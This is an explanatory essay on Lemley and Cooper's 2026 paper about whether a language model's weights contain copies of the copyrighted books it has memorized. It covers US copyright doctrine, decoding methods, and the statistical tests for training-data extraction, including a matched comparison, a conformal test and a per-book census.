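# Lemley and Cooper on whether a language model contains copies of the works it has memorized

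## What the paper asks, and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, a file of billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on an enormous amount of text. That text usually includes copyrighted books, and some models can reproduce parts of them almost word for word. In an extreme case, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given only a short snippet from the novel's opening.

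Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, ask whether, under US copyright law, the file of weights of a model that can reproduce a novel is a copy of that novel, even if nobody ever asks the model for it. A printed book is a copy even if no one reads it, and so is an e-book file that no one opens. If the weights are a copy in the same way, a developer makes another copy of the novel whenever it duplicates the model or lets someone download it.

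Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a particular work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Under that test, a model could contain a copy of one novel but not of another, even if its developer trained it on both. They find this result unsatisfying as policy and would prefer a rule based on whether the model generates infringing output, regardless of what its weights contain.

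Mark Lemley teaches law at Stanford, A. Feder Cooper teaches computer science at Yale, and the two contributed equally. In January 2026 Lemley told the reporter behind The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026) that he wasn't sure whether a model "contains" a copy of a book or only a set of instructions for making one on request. By April he was leaning towards ease of extraction as the test. According to notes on his talk at a Stanford conference by the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Commemorating 50 Years of the Copyright Act, part 2*, he suggested that a work is probably in the model if it comes out easily, and probably not if it comes out only for a person who already knows the text and keeps trying. Lemley and Cooper posted a preprint on July 17, 2026 and revised it on November 23. The *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* published the paper on its site in November,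 in volume 41, starting at page 837.

Lemley and Cooper disclose that Lemley represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including *Andersen v. Stability AI*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and that he was not working for any clients as of July 2026. Cooper has a different stake, since much of the technical evidence comes from Cooper's own earlier research, some of it with Lemley. The conclusion is hard to read as advocacy for the AI companies, because a ruling that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of a Harry Potter novel would hurt Meta. But the output-only rule that Lemley and Cooper would like to see would help every developer, and a reader may want to keep the disclosure in mind when considering that proposal.

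### The copyright terms

The US Copyright Act gives a copyright owner several exclusive rights, and the one at issue here is the right to reproduce the work in copies. Anyone else who makes a copy infringes unless the owner permits it or a defence or exception applies. It generally doesn't matter at this stage whether anyone reads the copy. The Act defines a "copy" and what it means for a work to be "fixed" in one, but these definitions date from 1976 and fit a file of weights poorly.

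A copy need not be exact or complete. Courts ask whether the second work is substantially similar to the first in its protected expression, roughly the author's particular words and arrangement, and not the facts, ideas or general style. Part of a book is enough if the part is more than trivial. So if a model could reproduce only one chapter, with American spellings where the original had British ones, neither difference would rule out a copy.

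A derivative work is a new work based on an older one, such as a translation, a film version or an abridgment. The right to make these also belongs to the copyright owner. But courts treat something as a derivative work only if it is substantially similar to the original in protectable expression. A plaintiff therefore can't win on this ground merely by showing that the defendant used the original in the process of making something else.

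Fair use is a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to find a use fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character. They judge each use separately, so copying a million books to train a model might be fair even if outputting a chapter for a user is not.

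Lemley and Cooper ask whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work, a question that comes before fair use. The developer would need a fair use defence for the weights only if a court found a copy there, of a novel for example. That finding alone would not make anyone liable, because the developer could still argue that the copy was fair.

### Training data, model and output

A developer copies works when it assembles training data. Books3, a collection that Meta used for its Llama models, holds about 200,000 e-books taken from file-sharing networks and converted to plain text. These are copies regardless of how neural networks work. The defendants concede this and argue that fair use excuses the copying.

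The other familiar place to look for infringement is a model's output. If a chatbot displays the lyrics of a song, the displayed text may infringe copyright regardless of what the model's weights contain.

The model comes between the two. Suppose a developer finishes training and deletes every book it used. The weights remain, and if they embody one of those books closely enough, they may be another copy that lasts as long as the model file does. A blog post by GenLaw, a research project on generative AI and law, describes a longer "supply chain" with many more places where copyright matters, but Lemley and Cooper need only these three.

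According to Tushnet, Lemley complained in his Stanford talk about the extreme positions litigants take in the AI cases. Some say that models include no content at all, and others that their output is just a collage of their training data. Lemley thought neither was true.

More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending, and most challenge the use of works in training. Two federal trial judges in California held in 2025, in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, that training language models on books was fair use, although the *Kadrey* judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. A federal appeals court has since rejected a fair use defense on rather different facts. ROSS Intelligence had used editorial material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing research tool. Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026),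 writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held on September 29 that this was not fair use, because ROSS aimed to compete directly and used the material for a highly similar purpose.

That was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Its reach is unclear. Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* that the judges stressed the case did not concern generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect parties in the generative AI suits to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately. Lemley and Cooper cite the trial court's decision against ROSS but not the appeal, so their remark that US courts have so far held training to be fair use now needs a qualification.

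Larger cases are still undecided. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on November 2 that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling in their suit against OpenAI. In October, a California judge in a dispute over song lyrics seemed open to the argument that Anthropic's training was fair use, and added that "mash-up" lyrics in the model's output might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*.

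Scholars also disagree about training. Some, in Lawfare's summary, call it non-expressive because models rarely produce anything substantially similar to the works they trained on. Others answer that the point of training is to generate material that imitates those works and competes with them. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory, defended the non-expressive view at a Berkeley symposium in April, as Tushnet (2026) records in *Panel 6*. Copyright developed around the printing press, when people made copies to reach an audience. Sag doubts that a hidden intermediate copy that no one will ever read should count against the person who made it. He was talking about copies made on the way to a finished product, but a novel in a model's weights that no one requests raises much the same doubt.

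Until November 2025, courts and litigants had paid little attention to the copyright status of the model itself. One reason is that the early plaintiffs who did challenge the model made an argument that was easy to reject. They claimed it was a derivative work simply because the developer had trained it on their books or pictures. The court in *Andersen*, a suit by artists, dismissed that claim in 2023, and the judge in *Kadrey* called the same theory "nonsensical" in November of that year. Those rulings rejected the idea that every model is by definition an infringing version of everything in its training data, but left open whether a given model contains a given book, which depends on evidence about that model and that book.

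The training cases also gave the courts no occasion to ask whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorized. If a defendant admits to copying a book into its dataset, the parties can argue about fair use without anyone examining the weights. There was also less evidence of memorization then. In later experiments on downloadable models, Cooper found that they had memorized much more text from books than researchers had understood.

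In November 2025, a German court found that the model behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data. No US court has yet decided the question.

### How a language model produces text

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. A common word is often a single token, but an unusual name such as Dursley may take two or more.

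Training begins with a dataset and an architecture, which is a design for how the weights combine to turn a stretch of text into predictions. An automatic procedure then goes through the dataset and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The loss at a given position is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a 90% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a 1% chance. The weights stop changing when training ends, unless somebody later trains the model further.

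The trained model takes a prompt and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "cat" might get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Models that work this way are called "autoregressive", and they remain the dominant kind.

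The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated with all the earlier tokens in view:

P(t₁, t₂, … , tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, … , tₙ₋₁)

Small differences in the probability of each token compound over a long passage. If every token in a run of fifty has a 90% chance, the full run has a chance of about 0.5%. At 99% per token, the full run's chance is about 61%, and at 99.9% it is about 95%. A model can therefore recite a long passage reliably only if it assigns a very high probability to nearly every token.

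The decoding rule, which picks each token, is not part of the weights. For example, given the prompt "Harry", a model might assign a 50% chance to "Potter", 40% to "Truman", and 10% to all other tokens combined (these numbers are invented).

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It prints "Potter" every time.

Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt gives "Potter" on about 50% of runs and "Truman" on about 40%. A common variant, top-k sampling, excludes the many unlikely, odd choices by keeping only the k most probable tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100%. With k set to 2, "Potter" rises to about 56% and "Truman" to 44%, and no other word can appear.

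Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at each step and ranks them by the probability of the whole sequence so far. Suppose "Potter" has a 50% chance of following "Harry" and "Truman" has a 40% chance, while the most likely next token has a 20% chance after "Harry Potter" and a 90% chance after "Harry Truman". Greedy decoding picks "Potter" and ends up with a sequence whose probability is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A beam search that keeps two candidates also tries "Truman" and returns that sequence, whose probability is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Beam search is deterministic and often finds a more probable passage than greedy decoding does, though it can miss the most probable one.

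The decoding rule changes the answer in that example, but it would hardly matter with the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B this prompt with greedy decoding, and it produced the verbatim opening of the first Harry Potter novel. At every step in their illustration, one token had a very high probability, so sampling would very likely give the same few words. English grammar doesn't explain these probabilities, as Lemley and Cooper point out, since any number of sentences could begin with a couple called Dursley. They used beam search to generate the whole book.

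The prompt in that experiment is a fragment of the novel, not a request for it. Llama 3.1 70B comes in two versions, one of which its developer has tuned for conversation. The experiment used the other, which continues whatever text it receives.

In principle, greedy decoding and beam search give the same output each time. In practice, changing the hardware or the numerical precision of the loaded weights can occasionally change which token ranks highest, though Lemley and Cooper got the same Harry Potter text on each type of hardware they tried. With sampling, the output normally varies, so a passage may appear on one run and not on the next even though the weights haven't changed. The word "probabilistic" in the paper's title refers to this variation. Copyright law has usually dealt with files that return the same content whenever someone opens them, and US courts have rarely had to consider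 a file that returns a protected work only some of the time.

### The model and the product around it

Everything so far concerns a model on its own. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, are available in this form. Anyone can download the weights, run them on a suitable computer and choose the decoding rule. Researchers like these models because this access lets them read the probability of each token directly.

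Most people instead use a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The company keeps the weights on its own machines and surrounds them with other software, which may alter the user's prompt before it reaches the model or block some of the model's output. A product can therefore block a page of a novel that its model would produce if run alone.

A chatbot's refusal to recite a book doesn't prove that the book is absent from its weights. Results from a bare open-weight model also don't show what customers can get from a commercial chatbot. If the legal test is how easily someone can extract the work, a court will have to decide whether to test the model alone or the product with its filters on.

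## Memorization: in what sense a book can be in a model's weights

A filter changes what a chatbot's users see but not the model's weights, and memorization concerns the weights. Loosely speaking, a model has memorized a passage if training has led it to give that sequence of words an unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on 3 in 95% of rolls but can still land on the other five numbers. Training may also concentrate the probability on several near-identical versions of the passage, such as ones that differ only in punctuation.

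The word "memorization" suggests a student preparing for an exam, and Lemley and Cooper call it an unfortunate choice. They keep it because it is the standard term in machine learning, where it implies nothing about understanding.

*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorization for lawyers. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. A loose paraphrase doesn't qualify because it isn't near-exact, nor does an imitation of an author's style, because it doesn't reproduce any specific text.

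Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate the boundary of memorization with two image generators. When researchers gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it returned a slightly grainy version of a particular photograph of her from its training data, so it had memorized that photograph. A user asked DALL·E 3 for Darth Vader getting into a bike accident in Telford, and got pictures in which the character was easy to recognize. No such scene exists in the films, so the model must have combined what it had learned about Darth Vader and about bike accidents, which isn't memorization. The pictures might still infringe the copyright in the character. Conversely, a model could memorize Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, which is in the public domain, without infringing anything.

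### Learning, memorizing and getting the text out

AI companies often say that their models learn only patterns. Anthropic, for example, told a court that Claude's parameters store "statistical correlations" and not the texts of the training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a pattern can be as specific as you like. One pattern is that 4K images are 3,840 pixels wide, which a model can learn without retaining any picture. Another is that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that learned enough patterns like this second one would have memorized the novel.

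Some memorization may even be necessary for learning. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) cites mathematical results showing that a model can't solve certain simple tasks unless it retains information about its training data. But some of these results show only that the model retains information, not whether that information is an author's expression or something that copyright doesn't protect.

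Other terms describe how memorized text comes out of a model. Regurgitation is the output of memorized text, whether or not the user wanted it. Lemley and Cooper use the term more narrowly, for output the user didn't seek, and note that researchers have rarely studied how often this happens. Extraction means deliberately prompting a model for memorized text and getting it. Reconstruction means recovering the text from the model by any method, including those that need no prompt.

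A model memorizes text during training but regurgitates it only when someone runs the model, if at all. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy. Google's database contains complete scans of the books, including text that searchers can never see, because the search tool shows only snippets and permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one whole page in every ten.

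### From the output back to the weights

Nobody can read a novel directly off a model's weights, so the claim that a model has memorized one usually rests on an inference from its output:

1. The model, running alone, outputs a long and distinctive passage that matches a particular text in its training data.
2. The prompt did not supply the passage.
3. Ordinary English, the genre and common knowledge don't make those exact words likely.
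4. The only other possible source is the weights, since a general-purpose decoding rule has no information about the passage.
5. So the weights contained information specific to that passage, which they acquired in training.

The first premise specifies a model running alone because a chatbot with web search might simply be copying a web page.

The second premise excludes a trick that the economist Tyler Cowen used to mock The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. Cowen pointed out that you could "find" the day's lead article in a toothpick if you measured it from exactly the right point and translated the resulting number into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that all the information comes from the instructions for measuring. They compare the toothpick to a program that prints whatever you type, which can produce an article only if you type it in first.

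A real chatbot can behave like that program. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which it had probably seen in training, and then a parody about spices that they had just written. It repeated both equally well, so repeating the real monologue was not evidence that it had memorized it.

In other cases the text clearly doesn't come from the prompt. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it usually stopped and produced unrelated text, some of which came from its training data. When the word was "book", the output included a near-exact copy of a biography of the fantasy writer Holly Black. The team recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200.

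The third premise needs the most care, because a capable model can guess a short or formulaic phrase it was never trained on. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, including Lemley, therefore count a passage as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training data.

A model that has memorized one passage of a book has not necessarily memorized the rest of it, let alone the other books in its training data. Lemley and Cooper warn against generalizing even about a single model.

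### What a failed extraction shows

A failed extraction proves much less than a successful one. The tester may have chosen the wrong prompt or decoding rule, or the developer may have trained the model to avoid outputting memorized text. OpenAI had claimed that its training methods kept ChatGPT from memorizing, but the repeated-word experiment revealed more memorized text in ChatGPT than in any other model the team tested. That text was already in the model; as Cooper and Grimmelmann say, the experiment didn't cause the memorization.

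Lemley and Cooper compare such text to the papyrus scrolls that Mount Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. The scrolls were too fragile to unroll, and scholars have only recently begun to read them, using scans and machine learning. The scrolls were still copies of their texts during the centuries when nobody could read them.

Cooper and colleagues say that when a passage fails their test, this is not evidence against memorization. That seems slightly too strong. If many good methods all fail on a passage, we can reasonably be more confident that the model didn't memorize it, and Cooper and Grimmelmann allow for degrees of confidence. But they know of no method that guarantees that a model hasn't memorized something it was trained on. The surest way to show that a model doesn't contain a text is to show that the text was never in the training data. A court would often have to decide on incomplete evidence,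 and the result might depend on who has the burden of proof.

The 2024 and 2026 definitions also differ in a way that could matter for copyright. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) define memorization by whether someone could reconstruct the text. Cooper and colleagues (2026) count a passage as memorized if its probability is too high for the model's general knowledge of language to explain, even if that probability is so low that no realistic number of attempts would produce the passage. They reserve the term "extractably memorized" for text that someone could obtain. So a finding that a model has memorized a passage in the 2026 sense doesn't by itself show that anyone could get the passage out.

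### What "store" means

On an ordinary disk, each file has its own stretch of 1s and 0s, and an index records where to find it. A model has no such index. Training on one example can change many weights, and each weight can contribute to many predictions.

Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine a model that has memorized a panel from a Scrooge McDuck comic. The model may have no "Scrooge McDuck" weight and no list of the weights that encode the panel. In general, nobody can identify the weights that hold a given passage or list everything a model has memorized. Lemley and Cooper stress that AI companies don't have this information either, so they aren't hiding it. Interpretability researchers are trying to work out how models represent things internally, but much of this remains unknown.

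In this sense, a model stores a passage if its weights encode enough information to make the passage very probable after a suitable prompt. The passage doesn't have to be in one place in the file.

People can't read a model's weights by eye, but they can't read a JPEG image file that way either. Cooper and Grimmelmann see a difference of degree, not of kind, in how people retrieve the content. Standard software can display any JPEG without further information from the user, whereas a model needs a prompt, and there may be no easy way to find one that works.

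### What "compress" means

In information theory, compression depends on prediction. An efficient code uses few bits for what is predictable and many for what is surprising. If a model gives the next token a probability p, the ideal code for that token has a length of

−log₂ p bits.

This is the training loss from the previous section in different units. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit to encode, one with a probability of 1% takes about 6.6 bits, and one with a probability of 99.9% takes about 0.0014 bits.

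Suppose two people have the same model, and one wants to send the other a text. The sender encodes each token using the model's probabilities, and the receiver runs the same model to recover the exact text, so the compression is lossless. If every token in a fifty-token passage has a probability of 10%, the message takes about 166 bits. If every token has a probability of 99.9%, it takes less than a tenth of a bit, because the receiver's model already supplies the passage.

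Lemley and Cooper warn against concluding that the model is a lossless archive of its training data. The same method can encode a novel written after the model's training ended, though it needs more bits. Needing few bits doesn't prove memorization either, since the numbers from one to a hundred in order also take few bits to encode. To be evidence of memorization, a passage must take few bits even though it would be hard to predict without having seen it.

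The same arithmetic shows why a short prompt can't be the source of a whole book. As an illustration, twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 330 bits. A 100,000-token novel would take 300,000 bits to specify if a model that had never seen it needed 3 bits per token. When a model recites such a novel from a twenty-token prompt, nearly all of the information must come from the weights.

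People also use "compression" for training itself, which turns a huge dataset into a much smaller file of weights. This compression is lossy overall, meaning that it permanently discards information. JPEG and MP3 files are also lossy, while ZIP files are lossless. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, boasted in 2022 that Stable Diffusion compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. He put the number of images at 2 billion, which leaves one or two bytes for each, about enough for a letter or two of text, so the file can't contain recognizable versions of most of them.

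A model can contain a few of the works it was trained on, as the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz shows. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web", and Cooper and Grimmelmann add that the blur is uneven. The model may have lost nearly all the detail of one text while keeping another almost perfectly. If it has memorized a passage exactly, it has compressed that passage losslessly.

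### Objections

Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, accepts that calling training "compression" is technically accurate but considers it thoroughly misleading for anyone who thinks of MP3s and JPEGs. Those formats discard the same kinds of detail from every file, by rules chosen in advance, and the result is usually as good as the original for ordinary purposes. Memorization, by contrast, is patchy and hard to predict. A court therefore can't learn from the word how much of any particular work the model has kept, and Sag thinks people use it to avoid that empirical question.

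One of Sag's examples supports the complaint. At a hearing in *Bartz*, a speaker explaining the plaintiffs' expert's view said that zipping a file loses some of its contents, which is false, and that training likewise compresses expressive content into the model. The speaker concluded that the model just repeats its training data over and over.

Lemley and Cooper reply that Sag rejects the word because of its everyday associations, without dealing with the technical claim behind it. That doesn't really meet the objection, because Sag grants the technical claim and denies only that it reveals which works a model has memorized. Lemley and Cooper agree, since they say that compression in general doesn't make every training text retrievable. Sag's longer article, *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, treats the variation in memorization between models as one reason the legal boundary will be uneven.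 The remaining disagreement is about whether courts can use the word safely.

Aline Larroyed, a postdoctoral researcher at Dublin City University, objects to the file metaphor. In an information labs podcast about her paper *The Fallacy of the File*, she urged policymakers, "Don't write rules for filing cabinets when we are dealing with statistical models."

The Wolters Kluwer blog post *The city in panic over its chatty machines* makes a similar case at greater length. It describes models as function approximators (formulas with adjustable numbers that training fits to data) rather than databases. On this view, a rare verbatim output under adversarial prompting doesn't imply that the model contains an exact copy, just as a wine connoisseur can identify a vintage without having its chemical formula stored in their brain. Any reproduction would occur in the output. The post warns that treating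 weights as copies would burden universities and small firms, and recommends measures such as removing duplicates from training data.

Lemley and Cooper accuse Larroyed of taking the title of Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay too literally. They say that a model can store information without being arranged like a filing cabinet, and that extraction is possible only because the information is there. This is a good answer to the argument about format, because Cooper and Grimmelmann don't claim that anyone can find a bit-by-bit copy in the weights.

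The wine analogy is also weak, because a taster only has to tell a vintage apart from other wines to identify it, while a model that recites a chapter has to supply every word. The blog post's stronger point is that a few leaked passages don't show that training in general is copying, but Lemley and Cooper don't claim that they do. The post's warnings about research and small firms may be good reasons to choose one rule over another, but they are irrelevant to what the weights contain.

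Haviv and colleagues make the most serious objection, because they accept that a trained model encodes information about its training data but deny that successful extraction shows the model holds a copy. Standard software can open a PDF without any prior information about its contents, whereas extraction, they argue, is noisy, unreliable and dependent on what the tester already knows. In one study, researchers obtained passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting models with other passages from the book.

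They also give examples in which information is present but a copy arguably isn't. An encrypted PDF contains as much information as an ordinary one, but if nobody has the key, they doubt that it counts as a copy. And researchers have reconstructed images from scans of people's brain activity, although few would say that the brain contains a copy of the picture. The software in those studies had learned from many natural images and filled in whatever the scan didn't show. (Haviv and colleagues add a legal argument that the user who prompts the model is responsible for the copying.)

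Lemley and Cooper answer the brain-scan comparison by pointing out that a scanner records only an indirect trace, which a separate system then turns into a picture, whereas in extraction the model under study generates the text itself. Revealing a memorized passage may require the right prompt, but that doesn't mean the prompt supplied the passage, and a well-designed test rules out that possibility.

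The reply justifies inferring what is in a model's weights from its output, even if the model fills gaps in what it retained with its general knowledge of English. That knowledge is in the weights too, and testing the model on text it has not seen shows how well it can do without memorization.

This objection doesn't defeat the main claim of Haviv and colleagues, who had already conceded that the information is in the model. They ask how easily someone must be able to retrieve a work, and with how much prior knowledge, before whatever encodes it counts as a copy. Lemley and Cooper largely concede that ease of retrieval matters when they predict that courts will look at the effort extraction takes.

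Haviv and colleagues don't claim that a model can never contain copies. They want a neutral test, one that works like a PDF reader, which needs no prior information about the document it opens. The Harry Potter extraction comes fairly close, since it needed only a snippet from the novel's opening. A test that Cooper and colleagues use seems less neutral. It prompts the model with fifty tokens of a book, checks the next fifty, and repeats this throughout the text. It can show that the model memorized most of a book, but only someone who already has the book can run it.

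## Extraction: how it is measured and when it proves memorization

In the basic version of the standard test for extraction, a tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, prompts the model with the first half, and lets it continue by greedy decoding. The tester counts the passage as extracted only if the model's next 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, match the original exactly. AI developers often report results from this test when they release a model.

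The basic version gives a yes-or-no answer, which can mislead. Suppose a model is almost certain of 49 of the 50 target tokens, but gives the remaining one a 40% chance and a wrong token a 60% chance. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token, so the passage fails the test. But random sampling from the same prompt would produce the whole passage about 40% of the time.

### The extraction probability

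Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated how likely a model was to produce the target, using a measure that Jamie Hayes and colleagues had introduced. If the passage consists of tokens t₁ to t₁₀₀, its extraction probability is the product of the last 50 tokens' probabilities:

p = P(t₅₁ | t₁, … , t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁, … , t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁, … , t₉₉)

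These probabilities depend on the decoding rule. Cooper and colleagues used top-k sampling with k set to 40, so p is zero if any target token is not among the 40 most probable at its position.

The tester can calculate p without generating any text, by running the model once over the whole passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens. This works only if the tester can see those probabilities, as with an open-weight model.

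If each of the 50 target tokens has a probability of 90%, as in the earlier calculation, p is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, meaning the model would produce the target at least once in every thousand attempts on average. For 50 tokens, this requires an average probability of about 87% per token (a geometric mean, since 0.871⁵⁰ is about 0.001).

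Two unlikely words are enough to put a passage below the one-in-a-thousand threshold. If the model gives each of them a 1% chance, p can't exceed 0.01%, even if every other token is certain. Some passages are far above the threshold. Llama 1 30B had a 35% chance of completing a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so a tester would need fewer than three attempts on average.

The 0.1% threshold makes sense only for targets of about this length. If each token has a 90% probability, a 100-token target has a probability of 0.0027%. Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1% as a cautious standard for scientific evidence, and they say copyright law may need a different one. They also point out that newer methods can often extract a near-verbatim version of a passage close to the threshold on the first attempt, because those methods are deterministic.

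### When a match proves nothing

A high probability of producing a text isn't always evidence of memorization. The prompt may have supplied the text, as with ChatGPT and the *Star Trek* monologue. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured this effect with OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave its chat version the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and asked it to repeat them word for word.

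The model succeeded for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after its training cutoff, which it can't have memorized. A tester who tried only the first group could have reported a 70% extraction rate.

Getting a model to repeat a text doesn't show that it memorized the text if the prompt supplies it, and a more sophisticated extraction test can have the same flaw. In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed searching for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given text, and counting the text as memorized if the prompt has fewer tokens than the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with a slightly looser criterion for success and found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take".

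They also found a 22-token prompt that made the model produce a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, who made it during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. The prompt contained several of the remark's words. The Gretzky line may well be in the model's weights, but passing this test doesn't prove it.

### The matched comparison

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose running every extraction test on both training text and similar text from outside the training data, which they call a matched comparison. Any success on the outside text must come from something other than memorization, such as a helpful prompt or predictable wording. The success rate on the outside text is therefore the baseline that the rate on training text has to exceed.

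They tried this on the version of OLMo 2 32B that isn't tuned for conversation. For the training text, they randomly sampled 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023. For the controls, they sampled 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They used the first 50 tokens of each passage as the prompt and tested targets of 10 and 50 tokens with greedy decoding.

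With 10-token targets, the model exactly reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, while the controls gave a false-positive floor of 1.84%. Predictability alone could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction, but the comparison can't show which matches those are.

With 50-token targets, the model reproduced only 37 of the training passages (0.74%), but the floor fell to 0.04%. Even that was too high, because it came from one control passage that turned out to contain text from the model's training data.

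### The conformal test

Greedy decoding offers no way to adjust how strict the test is, because each passage either matches or doesn't. Extraction probabilities do, since a tester can move the threshold up or down. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set it with a conformal test, a statistical method that ranks a new observation among known ones. It works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, say 0.1%.
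2. Collect N control passages and calculate the extraction probability of each.
3. Calculate the extraction probability of the training passage in question.
4. Count the controls that score at least as high as this passage, and call the number c.
5. Claim memorization only if (1 + c) / (N + 1) is no greater than the chosen rate.

If four of 5,000 controls score at least as high as the passage, the fraction is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. A fifth such control would raise it to about 0.12%, so the passage must score higher than the fifth-highest control for the fraction to stay below 0.1%.

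This limits false positives. If the passage was never in the training data and is otherwise just like the controls, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 5,001 passages. Its chance of ranking in the top five is therefore 5/5,001, whatever the distribution of scores.

The guarantee assumes that, without memorization, the training passages would score just like the controls. If they were more formulaic than the 2024 passages, they would score higher even without memorization. With 5,000 controls, the test also can't support a false-positive rate below 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. It is less serious if a control passage was in the training data without the tester knowing, because that tends to raise the threshold and lead the tester to make fewer claims.

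On the Wikipedia passages, with the rate set at 0.1%, the threshold for 10-token targets was a probability of 0.95, so a phrase that short counted as memorized only if the model was almost certain to produce it. The threshold for 50-token targets was about 0.000009. At that length, the fixed 0.1% threshold is more than a hundred times stricter than it needs to be for this model and this kind of text.

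Short targets produce more raw matches than long ones, but each match is weaker evidence of memorization. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence of memorization for 2.64% of the 50-token targets but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

### Testing a single book

An extraction rate for a sample of Wikipedia passages doesn't help a novelist suing an AI company, who wants to know about one novel. To study individual books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran what they call a census. They paired a book from Books3 with one that the same author published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. They then moved a 100-token window through both books in small, overlapping steps and calculated the extraction probability at each step.

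They used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. Before setting it, they left the older book intact but removed quotations of earlier works from the newer one. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the pair. Over 50 tokens, these correspond to average probabilities of about 29% and 38% per token. No 50-token passage of the newer books' own prose exceeded the threshold for its pair. The table gives the share of each older book's characters that lie in passages above the threshold.

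| Book in the training data | Newer book for comparison | Share above the threshold | Share above a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* (Dan Brown) | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* (Suzanne Collins) | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* (Ta-Nehisi Coates) | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* (Joseph Finder) | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | one passage | at most one passage |

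The census gives no guaranteed false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so they aren't independent draws, and the threshold is the highest score in a single book. Another new novel by Dan Brown might contain a more predictable sentence and raise the threshold. But the last column shows that more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* would still be above a threshold 100,000 times higher. It is also reassuring that the method found almost nothing in *Killer Instinct*, which was in the training data too.

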